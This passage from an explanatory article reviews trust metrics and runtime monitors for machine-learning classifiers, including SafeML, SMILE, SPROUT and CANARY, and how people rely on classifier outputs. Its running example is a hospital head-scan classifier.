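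One reason is that irrelevant measurements can outweigh the relevant ones. Suppose the hospital adds 1,000 measurements that have nothing to do with bleeding, and each adds about 1 to every squared distance. The patient's distances of 2 and 6 become √1,004 and √1,036, or 31.7 and 32.2. Her score drops from 3 to 1.02, although the measurements related to bleeding haven't changed.

The amount of data needed also grows very quickly with the number of measurements. Jiang and colleagues prove a bound on the error in locating a class's dense region. In many dimensions, this bound shrinks like n^(−1/(2D)), where n is the number of cases and D is the number of measurements. To halve it, the hospital would need 4^D times as many scans, which is about 1,000 times for five measurements and a million times for ten. They prove a much better rate for data that lie near a surface with few dimensions, as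 images of heads might, but their results on images suggest that this improvement isn't enough in practice.

Choosing the right measurements would help but is hard to do in advance. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) used feature distances to recognise kinds of images that a network had not seen in training. Keeping only the most useful dimensions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed examples of the new images to find those dimensions, and the dimensions that worked best for one kind made the method worse at recognising others.

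### SafeML and the distance between two batches

SafeML, the batch monitor that can serve as a wrapper's scope check, also relies on distance. The method, which Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020) introduced in *SafeML*, first stores the cumulative distribution of every feature for each class in the training data, a curve that gives the share of cases at or below any value. In use, the system collects a buffer of new inputs, groups them by the class the classifier assigns, and compares their curves with the stored ones. If the distance is small, the system accepts the classifier's outputs. If it is somewhat too large, the system collects more data, and if it is far too large, the system hands over to a person or another method.

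As an example of how to compute the distance, suppose four training scans have brightness values of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the four most recent scans have values of 4, 6, 8 and 12.

| Brightness | Share of training scans at or below | Share of recent scans at or below | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
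| 7 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the two curves, 0.50. The Wasserstein distance is the area between them. Multiplying each gap by the distance to the next brightness value and adding the results gives 3.5. If the brightest recent scan had a value of 32 instead of 12, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance would still be 0.50, but the Wasserstein distance would rise to 8.5. The Wasserstein distance is therefore more sensitive to how far values have moved, but its size depends on the units of measurement.

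Four scans are too few to draw a conclusion, because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance would be 0.50 or more 77% of the time even if both groups came from the same population. In 2021, Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues added a check for this in *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*. It resamples the data 1,000 times to estimate how often a distance that large would arise by chance, and ignores distances that could easily be accidental.

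#### What a batch can't tell the doctor

SafeML evaluates inputs in batches, so it cannot by itself show whether a single decision is trustworthy. One very strange scan in a buffer of 120 moves the curve of recent scans, and therefore the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, by at most 1/120 (about 0.008). The system would almost certainly accept the whole batch, including the strange scan. If 100 of the 120 scans were strange, it would reject the 20 ordinary ones along with them. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) says that a monitor has to detect both single unfamiliar inputs and shifts in aggregated data.

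The buffer also causes a delay. The 2021 paper warns that SafeML may not handle a sudden shift well when time is short. In its test on traffic signs, the buffer held 15 images. The network misclassified 15 of 450 images of a 60 km/h sign. A buffer filled with those 15 errors would be much easier to spot than one in real use, which would contain an average of half an error at that accuracy.

Comparing one feature at a time can miss a change completely. Suppose large spots were always bright and small ones always dark in the training data, but a scanner change reverses this. If the distributions of size and brightness each stay the same, the distance for each feature is zero, even though every scan now shows a combination absent from the training data.

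In the original paper, Aslansefat and colleagues also tried to estimate the classifier's accuracy from the distances, with mixed results. On artificial data in which opposite corners of a square belong to the same class, a method that can draw only a straight boundary was right 59% of the time on average and 51% in the worst of ten rounds. The estimate from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was 77%, and one from a combination of two other distances was 99%. For four more flexible classifiers, which were right about 99% of the time, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov estimate was 93%. Overestimating the accuracy of the poor classifier is the more dangerous mistake. Aslansefat and colleagues also acknowledge that some classifiers tolerate certain shifts, so a large distance does not always imply many errors.

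### How many samples, and how far is too far?

SafeML's users have to choose a buffer size and a threshold. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) looked for a systematic way to set both. They used CARLA, an open driving simulator, with an autopilot that drove in one of three styles. The safe style stayed 30% below the speed limit and obeyed every sign, the moderate style drove at the limit and ignored half the signs, and the dangerous style drove 30% above the limit and ignored every sign. The researchers trained classifiers to identify the style from the driving data.

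The buffer size comes from power analysis, which calculates how many samples a test needs to detect a difference of a given size with a chosen probability. The largest number for any driving style was 91. Multiplied by a safety factor of 1.3 and rounded up, this gave a buffer of 120 samples, or four seconds of driving at 30 frames per second. A car at 50 km/h travels about 56 metres in that time.

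They then checked whether wrong outputs really lie further from the training data. These are the average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances for the three classifiers:

| Classifier | Right outputs | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.019 | 0.083 |
| Random forest | 0.034 | 0.107 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.058 | 0.177 |

Small groups tend to give larger distances by chance, and there were fewer wrong outputs than right ones. Farhad and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with random samples of varying size from each group, and the wrong outputs were always further from the training data.

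To set the threshold, they started from the average distance of the wrong outputs and raised it in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation. At each step they counted how many bad and how many good batches set off the alarm. For moderate driving, they found a workable threshold for every distance measure except Kolmogorov–Smirnov. The trade-off between real and false alarms was far worse for dangerous driving, which is a serious weakness because that is where an alarm matters most.

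The test was also easier than real use. In a bad batch, all 120 outputs were wrong, while in a good one, 96 were right. Any driver would want to know about a batch with 60 errors, but the test counted it as neither good nor bad. The 120 frames came from four seconds of the same drive, so they are far from independent. If the correlation between frames were 0.5, they would be equivalent to about two independent samples under the formula used earlier for blood cells.

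The second test used a network that recognised German traffic signs with 99.73% accuracy. This left too few errors to study, so the researchers removed one class of sign from training and treated it as outside the network's scope, which lowered the accuracy to 97.5%. A suitable threshold then completely separated right and wrong outputs. However, most of the wrong outputs were signs of the missing class, so the result is mainly evidence that SafeML can recognise a new kind of sign, and weaker evidence that it can detect errors on familiar ones.

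#### Why not use a second neural network?

Another way to recognise unfamiliar inputs is to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input and tries to rebuild it. If it rebuilds an image badly, the image is probably unlike its training images. Farhad and colleagues prefer a statistical distance because the autoencoder is itself a black box, which makes it hard to give guarantees about the system.

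This is a good reason when the features have a clear meaning. If an alarm shows that recent scans are brighter than those in training, the hospital knows to check the scanner. In the traffic-sign test, however, the researchers computed distances from the network's last layer rather than from the pixels. Those features have no obvious meaning, and reading them requires access to the classifier's internals. The test therefore lost the two advantages that made the statistic attractive, which were that it could be explained and that it worked with a black-box classifier.

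### From a distance to a probability of system failure

Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, used a Bayesian network to combine SafeML with other information about a group of vehicles in which automated cars closely follow a human driver. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked quantities in which the probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities that feed into it. The inputs here include the traffic sign that a classifier reports, SafeML's result, the car's speed, the gap to the next car and the quality of the sensors. The network outputs a probability for each of six states, from fully safe to a critical failure of the classifier.

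In one example, a SafeML alarm about the classifier made the car switch to a more cautious mode, even though the speed, the gap and the sensors were all acceptable. The alarm raised the probability of the critical state from 4% to 54% and lowered that of the fully safe state from 42% to 2%.

The 54% depends on the probabilities built into the network, and the experiment doesn't test whether it matches how often such cars fail. The alarm is also only a yes or a no, so a slightly unusual sign and an unrecognisable one both give 54% if everything else is equal.

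This version of SafeML evaluates a single image by treating its pixels as the batch. For each of the three colour channels, it compares the distribution of pixel values with that of training images of the predicted class. By the paper's formula, one significant difference is enough to reject the image, although the text describes a stricter rule at one point. The distributions don't depend on where the pixels are, so scrambling the image would not change the distance. The method would flag a dark photograph of a sign as suspicious, but it might not flag one with normal colours and the wrong number on the sign.

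Single images also vary a lot, and many good ones differ from the average of their class. In a table of ten examples, the monitor rejected all six wrong outputs and two of the four right ones. The researchers describe the false alarms as harmless because the car only becomes more cautious. That may be true if false alarms are rare, but the tests concentrated on misclassified images, so we can't estimate from them how rare false alarms are.

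Others have adapted the idea to new settings, and a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning cites SafeML. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a closely related method for monitoring classifiers of unsafe text. It applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance to windows of 100 or 200 of the classifier's own scores, which an outsider can often see, instead of to input features. In *Q-SafeML*, Dunn, Aslansefat and Papadopoulos (2025) developed a version for machine learning on quantum computers that compares a model's right outputs with its wrong ones. On four data sets, the best correlation between any of their distances and accuracy was 0.54, but with only four points, a correlation would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant.

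### SMILE and the question of explanations

The same distances can help show which parts of an input led to an output. Aslansefat, Hashemian and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black boxes with a SMILE*, built on an older method called LIME. For an image, SMILE works like this:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar pixels, and make many copies with different patches removed at random.
2. Ask the classifier to label each copy.
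3. Measure the statistical distance between each copy and the original, and give closer copies more weight.
4. Fit a simple linear formula that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are present. The patches with the largest coefficients are the explanation.

The weight in the third step is exp(−distance²/σ²), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. With σ = 1, a copy at distance 0.5 has weight 0.78 and one at distance 2 has weight 0.02. LIME follows the same steps but uses a simpler geometric distance.

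In one test, the researchers used a model built to mislead explanation methods by making an unrelated feature look important. The unrelated feature received 99.6% of the total weight in LIME's explanation, 32.1% in SMILE's and 24.9% in that of SHAP, a popular method based on game theory. By these figures SHAP was the most robust, although the paper's summary ranks SMILE above both other methods. On a photograph of a dog, SMILE marked the animal slightly better than LIME did, but took four to five minutes instead of about one. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) extends the method to image-editing systems, where it shows which words of an instruction affected the result.

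#### Is an explanation evidence that the output is right?

An explanation shows what the output depended on, but not whether the output is correct. Aslansefat and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier that often labelled images containing a ruler as malignant, because doctors had frequently placed a ruler next to the malignant growths in the training images. If SMILE highlighted the ruler, a doctor would have good reason to distrust the output, although the growth might still be malignant. If SMILE highlighted the growth, she would know that the classifier had used the right part of the image, but it could still have classified the growth incorrectly.

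A hospital can measure whether explanations help to find errors. Suppose radiologists review the highlighted regions for its 1,000 scans without knowing which outputs were right. They find the region medically sensible for 850 of the 900 right outputs and 80 of the 100 wrong ones. The error rate is then 80/930, or 8.6%, when the region is sensible, and 20/70, or 29%, when it is not. In this made-up example, a strange explanation is a useful warning, but the error rate with a sensible one is only slightly below the overall rate of 10%. A sensible explanation may also be more persuasive than that small difference justifies.

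The explanation can be wrong too. SMILE's linear formula only approximates the classifier near one input. The test with the misleading model also shows that someone can design a classifier whose explanations look harmless. Aslansefat and colleagues write that an explanation can make a model more trustworthy only if the explanation itself is trustworthy.

### Are unfamiliar inputs the ones that classifiers get wrong?

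*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on landing aircraft by camera, gives the usual reason for rejecting unfamiliar inputs, which is that neural networks tend to do well on data from the same distribution as their training data and worse on other data. This is true on average, but rejecting unfamiliar inputs can still be a poor way to find errors. Suppose 100 of the hospital's 1,000 scans are unfamiliar, and the classifier gets 30 of them wrong (30%) and 70 of the 900 familiar ones wrong (7.8%). A monitor that rejected every unfamiliar scan would miss 70 of the 100 errors and discard 70 correct outputs.

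Two kinds of case break the link between distance and error:

| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scan | A typical sharp scan with no bleed | A faint bleed that looks like many healthy scans |
| Unfamiliar scan | A large, obvious bleed from a new, brighter scanner | A condition that was not in the training data |

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened small photographs to create images that were unfamiliar but easy to classify. The network's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80% at the first level of brightening, then to 55% and 38%. The images at the first level clearly differ from the training data, but a monitor that rejected them all would discard four correct outputs for every wrong one. There is also no obvious level of brightening at which a photograph becomes unfamiliar.

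The same network misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on. Their distance from the training data is zero, so a monitor that measures only this distance would accept all of them. The Trust Score would do better on these images because it also uses the labels. If its first step kept such an image, the distance to the true class would be zero, and so would the score. The score would not help with a new patient whose faint bleed puts her scan among the healthy ones.

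Guérin and colleagues then asked how many errors a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch. They paired each of three sets of familiar images with nine sets of unfamiliar ones and tested two networks on each pair, for a total of 54 experiments. The unfamiliar sets contained new classes of object, altered images, or images that an attacker had changed to fool the network. Because the researchers knew which set each image came from, they could simulate a perfect detector. Even for new classes, which a network always gets wrong, the detector missed more than 7% of all errors in most experiments, because the network also made errors on familiar images. For altered and attacked images, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct outputs.

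Ambiguity is a common reason for errors on familiar inputs. Li and colleagues studied photographs of several objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. More than one label could be right for each of these photographs. Networks were much less certain about them than about other familiar images, and the networks' uncertainty separated them from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Li and colleagues count this as a failure because they want to detect unfamiliar images. But for someone who wants to know whether a label is right, low confidence in an ambiguous image is a correct warning that a distance metric could easily miss.

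Distance can also miss an unfamiliar input that the classifier gets wrong. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two largely overlapped. A feature distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Similarly, a classifier trained only on "bleed" and "no bleed" could compute features for a tumour scan that resemble those of healthy scans, and a distance based on those features would not flag it.

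Guérin and colleagues recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch rather than the unfamiliar inputs they recognise, because the two tests can rank the same monitors differently. They also suggest setting up monitors without the misclassified training images, which are poor examples of what the classifier can handle. For one monitor that draws boxes around the familiar features of each class, this raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of its alarms that were justified stayed at 68%.

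## Which metrics catch errors in tests on stored data

A hospital can compare trust metrics by running its classifier on past scans with known diagnoses and counting how many errors each metric would have caught. Researchers do the same with public collections of labelled data, and their results depend heavily on what the collection contains. Familiar data resemble the training data, so most errors come from faint or ambiguous cases. Shifted data differ from the training data without anyone intending harm, as when scans come from a new machine. Manipulated data contain inputs that someone has altered to cause a wrong output. Khokhar and colleagues similarly divide the outputs that a monitor should reject into failures, unknowns and fakes, but their tests of SPROUT cover only failures.

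### A baseline that is hard to beat

Most comparisons start from the plain confidence score because it requires no extra computation. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) established this practice by measuring how well the largest class probability ranked a network's correct outputs above its wrong ones. It also reported the average confidence of wrong outputs to show that the score is misleading on its own.

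Two large comparisons in 2022 contradicted what researchers had often assumed, that methods for improving calibration or recognising unfamiliar inputs would also catch more errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and Klein, 2022) tested methods from several research fields on the same range of failures and found that the plain confidence score was the best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) covered many kinds of medical image and found that methods with better calibration or better recognition of unfamiliar inputs did not necessarily catch more errors on familiar ones.

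*From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Zhu and colleagues in which both kinds of method made a classifier's errors harder to detect.

### How SPROUT combines nine measures

SPROUT's accept-or-reject flag comes from a second classifier. Khokhar and colleagues feed it with up to nine measures, which fall into four groups:

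- Two use the class probabilities: the confidence score and the entropy.
- Three use the input alone. They check how many features lie outside their usual range, how uncertain a simple statistical model is about the case, and how badly an autoencoder rebuilds it.
- Three check whether other models agree with the label. The other models can be one separate classifier, a group of them, or many small models that each learned from part of the training data.
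- One checks whether the classifier gives the same label to the nearest training cases.

The researchers gathered 4 image datasets and 31 tabular datasets on subjects such as network attacks, forged biometric data and failing hard disks. They trained nine kinds of classifier on 26 of the tabular datasets and recorded the measures for more than 13 million outputs, along with whether each output was right. They then trained a random forest of 30 trees on this record to learn which combinations of values tend to accompany errors, and tested it on the other five tabular datasets. They repeated this with four other choices of test datasets. For images, they trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth, using each dataset as the test set once.

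Only this second classifier can be reused on a new dataset. The hospital would still need labelled scans to train the models that SPROUT uses for comparison.

#### From a perfect result to a poor one

SPROUT's best result came with logistic regression, a simple classifier, on a network-attack dataset called SDN20. The classifier was wrong on 22.63% of cases. SPROUT rejected 22.64% of its outputs, including all the wrong ones, so it discarded only about one correct output per 10,000 cases.

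SPROUT reduced the errors of AlexNet, an older image network, on food photographs (Food-101) from 16.7% to 3.3% of all images. It must have rejected at least 13.4% of the images to remove that many errors, so the error rate among the images it accepted was at least 3.8%.

SPROUT caught almost every error on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with few rejections. On photographs of flowers and of facial expressions (FER2013), it removed only a small share of the errors. Facial expressions are often ambiguous, so the comparison networks may have made the same mistakes as the main one, but the study doesn't test this explanation. SPROUT was also less effective on classifiers trained without labels. It at least halved their errors, but many remained on a dataset of pressure readings from an industrial plant.

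#### Why disagreement mattered most

The second classifier relied mainly on whether other models agreed with the label. These are the shares of its total weight for each group of measures:

| Measures | Tabular data | Images | Tabular data, classifiers trained without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with other models | 87% | 59% | 64% |
| Class probabilities | 6% | 33% | 15% |
| Input alone | 6% | 9% | 18% |
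| Agreement among neighbours | 0.4% | not used | 3% |

Another model can supply evidence the main classifier misses. If the hospital's classifier always overlooks a certain kind of faint bleed, a second model that has learned to recognise it would disagree, revealing the error.

Neighbour agreement can't do this, because SPROUT asks the same classifier to label the 19 nearest training cases and ignores their true labels. If those cases were also faint bleeds, the classifier would output "no bleed" for all 19, and the agreement would be perfect. Khokhar and colleagues left the measure out for images because searching for neighbours is slow and meaningful ones are hard to find.

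The weights don't show how well each measure would work alone. Confidence and entropy, for example, carry much of the same information, so the second classifier can divide the weight between them or give most of it to one.

Disagreement with another model is most useful when that model is better than the main one. On tabular data, SPROUT's comparison models included XGBoost, which usually classifies such data much better than logistic regression does. The SDN20 result looks as if a nearly perfect model had been used to reject every output that differed from its own. A hospital in that position should consider using the better model as its classifier, though it would then need another way to catch that model's errors.

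The comparison models also make SPROUT slow. Classification took about four times as long with SPROUT on tabular data and about five times as long in the other two settings. Khokhar and colleagues suggest that users with tight time limits choose faster measures and accept that they may catch fewer errors. It's unclear how many fewer, because the study compares SPROUT with an unmonitored classifier and doesn't report how many errors a hospital would catch if it rejected the same number of outputs, starting with those with the lowest confidence.

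### Familiar data: does distance add anything to confidence?

*ShiftGuard* includes the plain confidence score in its comparison, although on a much smaller scale. Despite its name, it tests only familiar data. Its single network misclassified 708 of 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10. The paper scores each output by confidence, by entropy, by the distance between the image's internal features and the average for the predicted class, and by combinations of these. Confidence and entropy gave almost the same results. The table shows how many errors remained among the accepted images:

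| Images accepted | Entropy | Distance | Confidence, entropy and distance combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 8 | 48 | 34 |
| 7,000 | 43 | 157 | 111 |
| 8,000 | 98 | 269 | 171 |
| 9,000 | 281 | 461 | 286 |

Adding distance to the other two scores made the ranking worse, especially among the images the network was most certain about. The paper suggests, but did not test, that these images have nearly identical confidence, so a little noise from the distance can reorder them. The distance also came from the same network as the confidence score, so it may have added little new information, whereas SPROUT's extra measures came largely from other models.

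A poor ranking also makes it harder to guarantee an error rate. The paper used calibration images to look for thresholds that kept the error rate among accepted images at or below 5%, with 95% confidence across all the thresholds it tried. With 1,000 calibration images, a threshold on entropy could accept 84.8% of the test images, and one on distance could accept 62.0%. With only 250, a threshold on entropy could still accept 70.8%, but no threshold on distance or the three-way combination met the requirement.

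These results come from one training run and a simple distance measure, so they don't rule out better distance measures. But like the larger comparisons, they favour confidence or entropy on familiar data. Disagreement with other well-trained models is also promising, but SPROUT's tests don't show how much it adds beyond confidence alone.

### Shifted data: the ranking can survive when the threshold fails

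*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tested whether distance is more useful when the images change. It focused on silent failures, which are wrong outputs with such high confidence that a system accepts them automatically. The paper compared 19 existing scores with a new one, CANARY, in 385 tests, using five image networks and 77 kinds of shifted image for each. The shifted images included 15 types of artificial corruption at five strengths, a set of natural photographs that are difficult for networks, and a set of drawings and other artistic versions of familiar objects.

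For three of the networks, these were the average AUROCs for separating right outputs from wrong ones:

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Trust Score | 0.8262 | 0.8357 | 0.8073 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.4939 | 0.5251 | 0.6837 |
| CANARY | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

Nearest-neighbour distance was no better than chance on the first network. The Trust Score did much better, but its AUROC matched or beat that of confidence in only 17 of the 385 tests and was 0.133 lower in the worst test.

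Shin and Kim explain that the features that best separate the classes already determine the network's confidence, so measuring distance along them mostly repeats the same information. CANARY therefore looks at what is left:

1. Find the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and remove them.
2. In the remaining features, measure the distance from the new image to its 100th-nearest correctly classified training image of the predicted class.
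3. Compare this distance, and the confidence score, with those of correctly classified validation images. This gives two values between 0 and 1, where a low value is unusual for a correct output.
4. Combine the two values:

combined score = w × ln(confidence value) + (1 − w) × ln(distance value)

The weight w was between 0.70 and 0.95, so confidence counts more than distance. With w = 0.9, an image with a confidence value of 0.60 and a distance value of 0.02 scores −0.85. An image with a confidence value of 0.45 and a distance value of 0.60 scores −0.77, so CANARY ranks it as safer even though the network is less confident about it.

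CANARY's AUROC matched or beat that of confidence in 379 of 385 tests and was never more than 0.0002 lower. The gains were also small, averaging 0.001 to 0.009 for the three networks in the table, and tended to be largest where confidence was weakest. CANARY needs the network's internal features, so a hospital with a black-box classifier couldn't use it. It also misses errors on images that look typical of the wrong class.

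Some distance scores do better on other data. On CIFAR-100 and corrupted versions of it, a score based on distance to the boundary between classes reached an AUROC of 0.801 for one network, compared with 0.792 for confidence and 0.796 for CANARY. On the larger image collection, the same score was up to 0.066 worse than confidence. A hospital would have to test such a score on its own classifier before relying on it.

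#### The same ranking with more errors

An AUROC measured on shifted data shows how well a metric separates right outputs from wrong ones within that data, but not whether an old threshold still gives an acceptable error rate. In the earlier hospital example, 2.4% of the outputs the metric accepted were wrong. Suppose a new scanner triples the classifier's errors from 100 to 300 per 1,000 scans, while the metric still catches 80% of errors and discards 7.8% of correct outputs. The metric would then accept about 705 outputs, of which 60 (8.5%) would be wrong, even though it separates right from wrong outputs as well as before.

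Kang and colleagues also show why the intended acceptance rate matters. They studied networks that divide street scenes into regions such as "road" and "car", using 1,306 images, some of which showed fog, night, rain or snow. They counted a region as a failure if it didn't overlap any real object of its class. On one network and one set of ordinary street scenes, one method of predicting failures had a higher AUROC than another (0.8420 against 0.8375), but it let through slightly more failures (24.7% against 24.5%) when each method accepted 90% of the regions in every image. Some of this discrepancy may arise because the AUROC pools all regions, while the failure rate gives each image equal weight.

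The choice of baseline also affected the conclusions. The method with the higher AUROC left fewer failures than an entropy score in all 12 comparisons across networks and sets of images, but it was not shown to do better than ranking regions by the simpler method's predicted probability of failure. The entropy score was a weak baseline because it measured uncertainty about whether a region would fail. It is low when failure is almost certain, so a system that relies on it may accept the worst regions.

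#### Good in snow, bad in fog

Older monitors for unfamiliar images were much less consistent. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) tested three of them on 79 datasets with a small, simple network. Each monitor's score was a correlation, which is 1 for perfect decisions, 0 for chance and −1 if every decision is wrong. One monitor, which tries to rebuild each image, scored 0.81 at recognising traffic signs in heavy snow as unfamiliar, but −0.28 for signs in dense fog. A hospital that tested such a monitor on only one kind of change could badly misjudge how well it works.

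The monitors also lowered performance on familiar data. For traffic signs, the network alone scored 0.96 on the same scale, but adding a monitor reduced the score to between 0.50 and 0.64 because false alarms cancelled correct outputs. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the monitors were no more accurate than a random one. Poor thresholds may explain part of this. In one test, a monitor flagged 99% of the familiar signs, so its threshold was unsuitable even if its ranking was good.

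On shifted data, the confidence score is still a good way to rank outputs, and CANARY can improve it a little for someone with access to the network. But the hospital would need newly labelled scans to check the threshold.

### Deliberately manipulated inputs

There is much less evidence on inputs altered to cause errors. In tests by Ferreira and colleagues, the three monitors scored between −0.23 and 0.19 on altered traffic signs and photographs. One missed 81% of the altered photographs, and another flagged every sign, whether altered or not.

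Kalita and Singh found that stability under small changes was useful on manipulated images. But in simulations by Guérin and colleagues, even a perfect detector of manipulated images missed errors on ordinary ones. Neither SPROUT nor CANARY has results on deliberately manipulated images.

Manipulation is also harder to test than natural change, such as a new scanner, because a person who knows how the hospital's monitor works may be able to find inputs that get past it. A test whose alterations target only the classifier therefore measures protection against someone who ignores the monitor. No metric in these tests is reliable enough to be the main defence, so the hospital would do better to prevent anyone from altering scans before they reach the classifier.

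### Right answers for the wrong reasons

All these tests count an output as a success if the label is right. But a classifier can get the right label from an irrelevant clue, and then fail when that clue disappears.

*Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that correctly labelled a product review as negative with high confidence. According to LIME, the explanation method on which SMILE builds, the most important words included "back", "the", "anything" and "through". Removing some of these words changed the output to "positive", even though the reviewer's complaints were still there.

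To find out how common this is, they assembled about 8,000 correct outputs from classifiers for tasks such as recognising hate speech, sorting software problems and identifying causes of mental distress. For each output, they compared the words that had influenced the classifier with human judgements of which words were relevant. Among correct outputs with a confidence of at least 0.8, 2% to 29% rested mainly on irrelevant words, depending on the dataset. Among those with lower confidence, 51% to 92% rested on relevant words. On most datasets, confidence was only slightly better than chance at separating outputs that rested on relevant words from those that rested on irrelevant words, and on one it was worse.

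They also built a program, TOKI, to check automatically whether the words that influenced an output reflect plausible reasoning. TOKI collects the words that influenced correct outputs on the training data, groups them by meaning, and keeps the groups related to the name of the class. If these words influence a new output at least as much as the other words do, TOKI classifies the reasoning as plausible. On the outputs about mental distress, TOKI correctly identified 94% of those with plausible reasoning and 78% of those without. A confidence threshold of 0.9 correctly identified 54% and 73%, respectively.

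TOKI depends on the explanation being accurate and on people knowing which words matter. A word that seems irrelevant to a reader could still be a real clue. TOKI is also slow with LIME. Checking one output on a laptop took an average of about three seconds to more than two and a half minutes, depending on the dataset. It may be more practical for inspecting a sample of outputs before a hospital buys a classifier than for warning a doctor who is waiting for a result.

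When a classifier reaches the right label by relying on a misleading clue in its training data, a trust metric that predicts errors perfectly would accept the output. If a hospital's stored scans contain the same clue, testing on them can't reveal that the classifier depends on it.

### Where the count itself can go wrong

The stored labels can also be wrong. If 1% of the hospital's diagnoses are incorrect, about 8 of the 850 scans accepted in the earlier example have the wrong label. If the classifier is right about those patients, about 8 of the 20 errors the test reports are label errors, and a good metric would score worse for accepting those scans. If the classifier learned from similar reports and repeats their mistakes, the test counts its wrong outputs as right.

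Reusing the same data makes it hard to know how well a method will do on other data. Khokhar and colleagues, Ferreira and colleagues and *ShiftGuard* all use CIFAR-10, and researchers have had years to develop methods that do well on it. *ShiftGuard* points out that accuracy can change even on new images collected by the same procedure.

Test data can also overlap with training data in less obvious ways. One of SPROUT's test datasets contains hard-disk records from 2020. The corresponding training datasets include a collection covering 2017 to 2020, which has 132,155 records, only six fewer than the four yearly datasets combined. The second classifier was therefore probably trained on the cases in that test. This affects only some of the results, and SDN20 has no such counterpart in the list.

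Choosing settings on the test data also makes results look better. Tung and colleagues chose the 0.9 confidence threshold and one of TOKI's main settings based on results from the same benchmark they used for the final comparison. Shin and Kim set CANARY's weight using only familiar images, but they justified comparing each image with its predicted class partly by results on the difficult photographs that also appear in their tests.

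*ShiftGuard* uses a more careful method, with separate images for training the network, fitting the scores, choosing the thresholds and testing the result. Its entropy threshold accepted 846 of the 1,000 calibration images, of which 15, or 1.8%, were misclassified. The upper bound on this error rate was 4.0%, after allowing for the 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size considered. On the test images, 2.05% of those accepted were misclassified, slightly more than in calibration but well within the bound.

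Finally, nobody acts on the outputs in these tests. SPROUT's error count leaves out rejected outputs, but in the hospital a doctor would have to read those scans. If doctors misread 10% of the 150 rejected scans, which are probably harder than average, that adds 15 wrong diagnoses to the 20 errors among the accepted outputs. The doctors might catch some of those 20 if they also read the accepted scans, or they might trust the monitor and overlook a bleed they would have noticed on their own.

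## How people decide when shown a trust metric

A metric that identifies a classifier's errors on stored data prevents errors in use only if the operator acts on it. Researchers test whether people do so in controlled experiments, where some participants see the metric and others don't. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports an early experiment with 30 instructor pilots. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network that helped to detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the network's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence change during the flight.

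The pilots who saw the changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and estimated the network's accuracy more precisely. This is good evidence for a case-by-case metric, because the pilots were professionals and the researchers counted stalls rather than opinions. But pilots can soon tell whether a response is working, while a doctor may wait days to learn whether she read a scan correctly. Many later experiments recruited members of the public online for tasks such as guessing incomes.

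### Counting when people follow the classifier

In a common design, each person first answers alone, then sees the classifier's output and answers again. Suppose a doctor reads 100 head scans this way. She and the classifier initially agree on 80 of them, and both are right on 76 and wrong on 4. With only two classes, exactly one of them is right on each of the other 20:

| The 20 disagreements | She switches | She keeps her answer | Total |
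|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Doctor right | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 13 | 7 | 20 |

The doctor alone got 82 scans right, and the classifier got 90. After seeing the classifier's answers, she got 89 right. She ignored the classifier four times when it was right (underreliance) and switched to its answer three times when it was wrong (overreliance). The tendency to accept a machine's output too readily is called automation bias.

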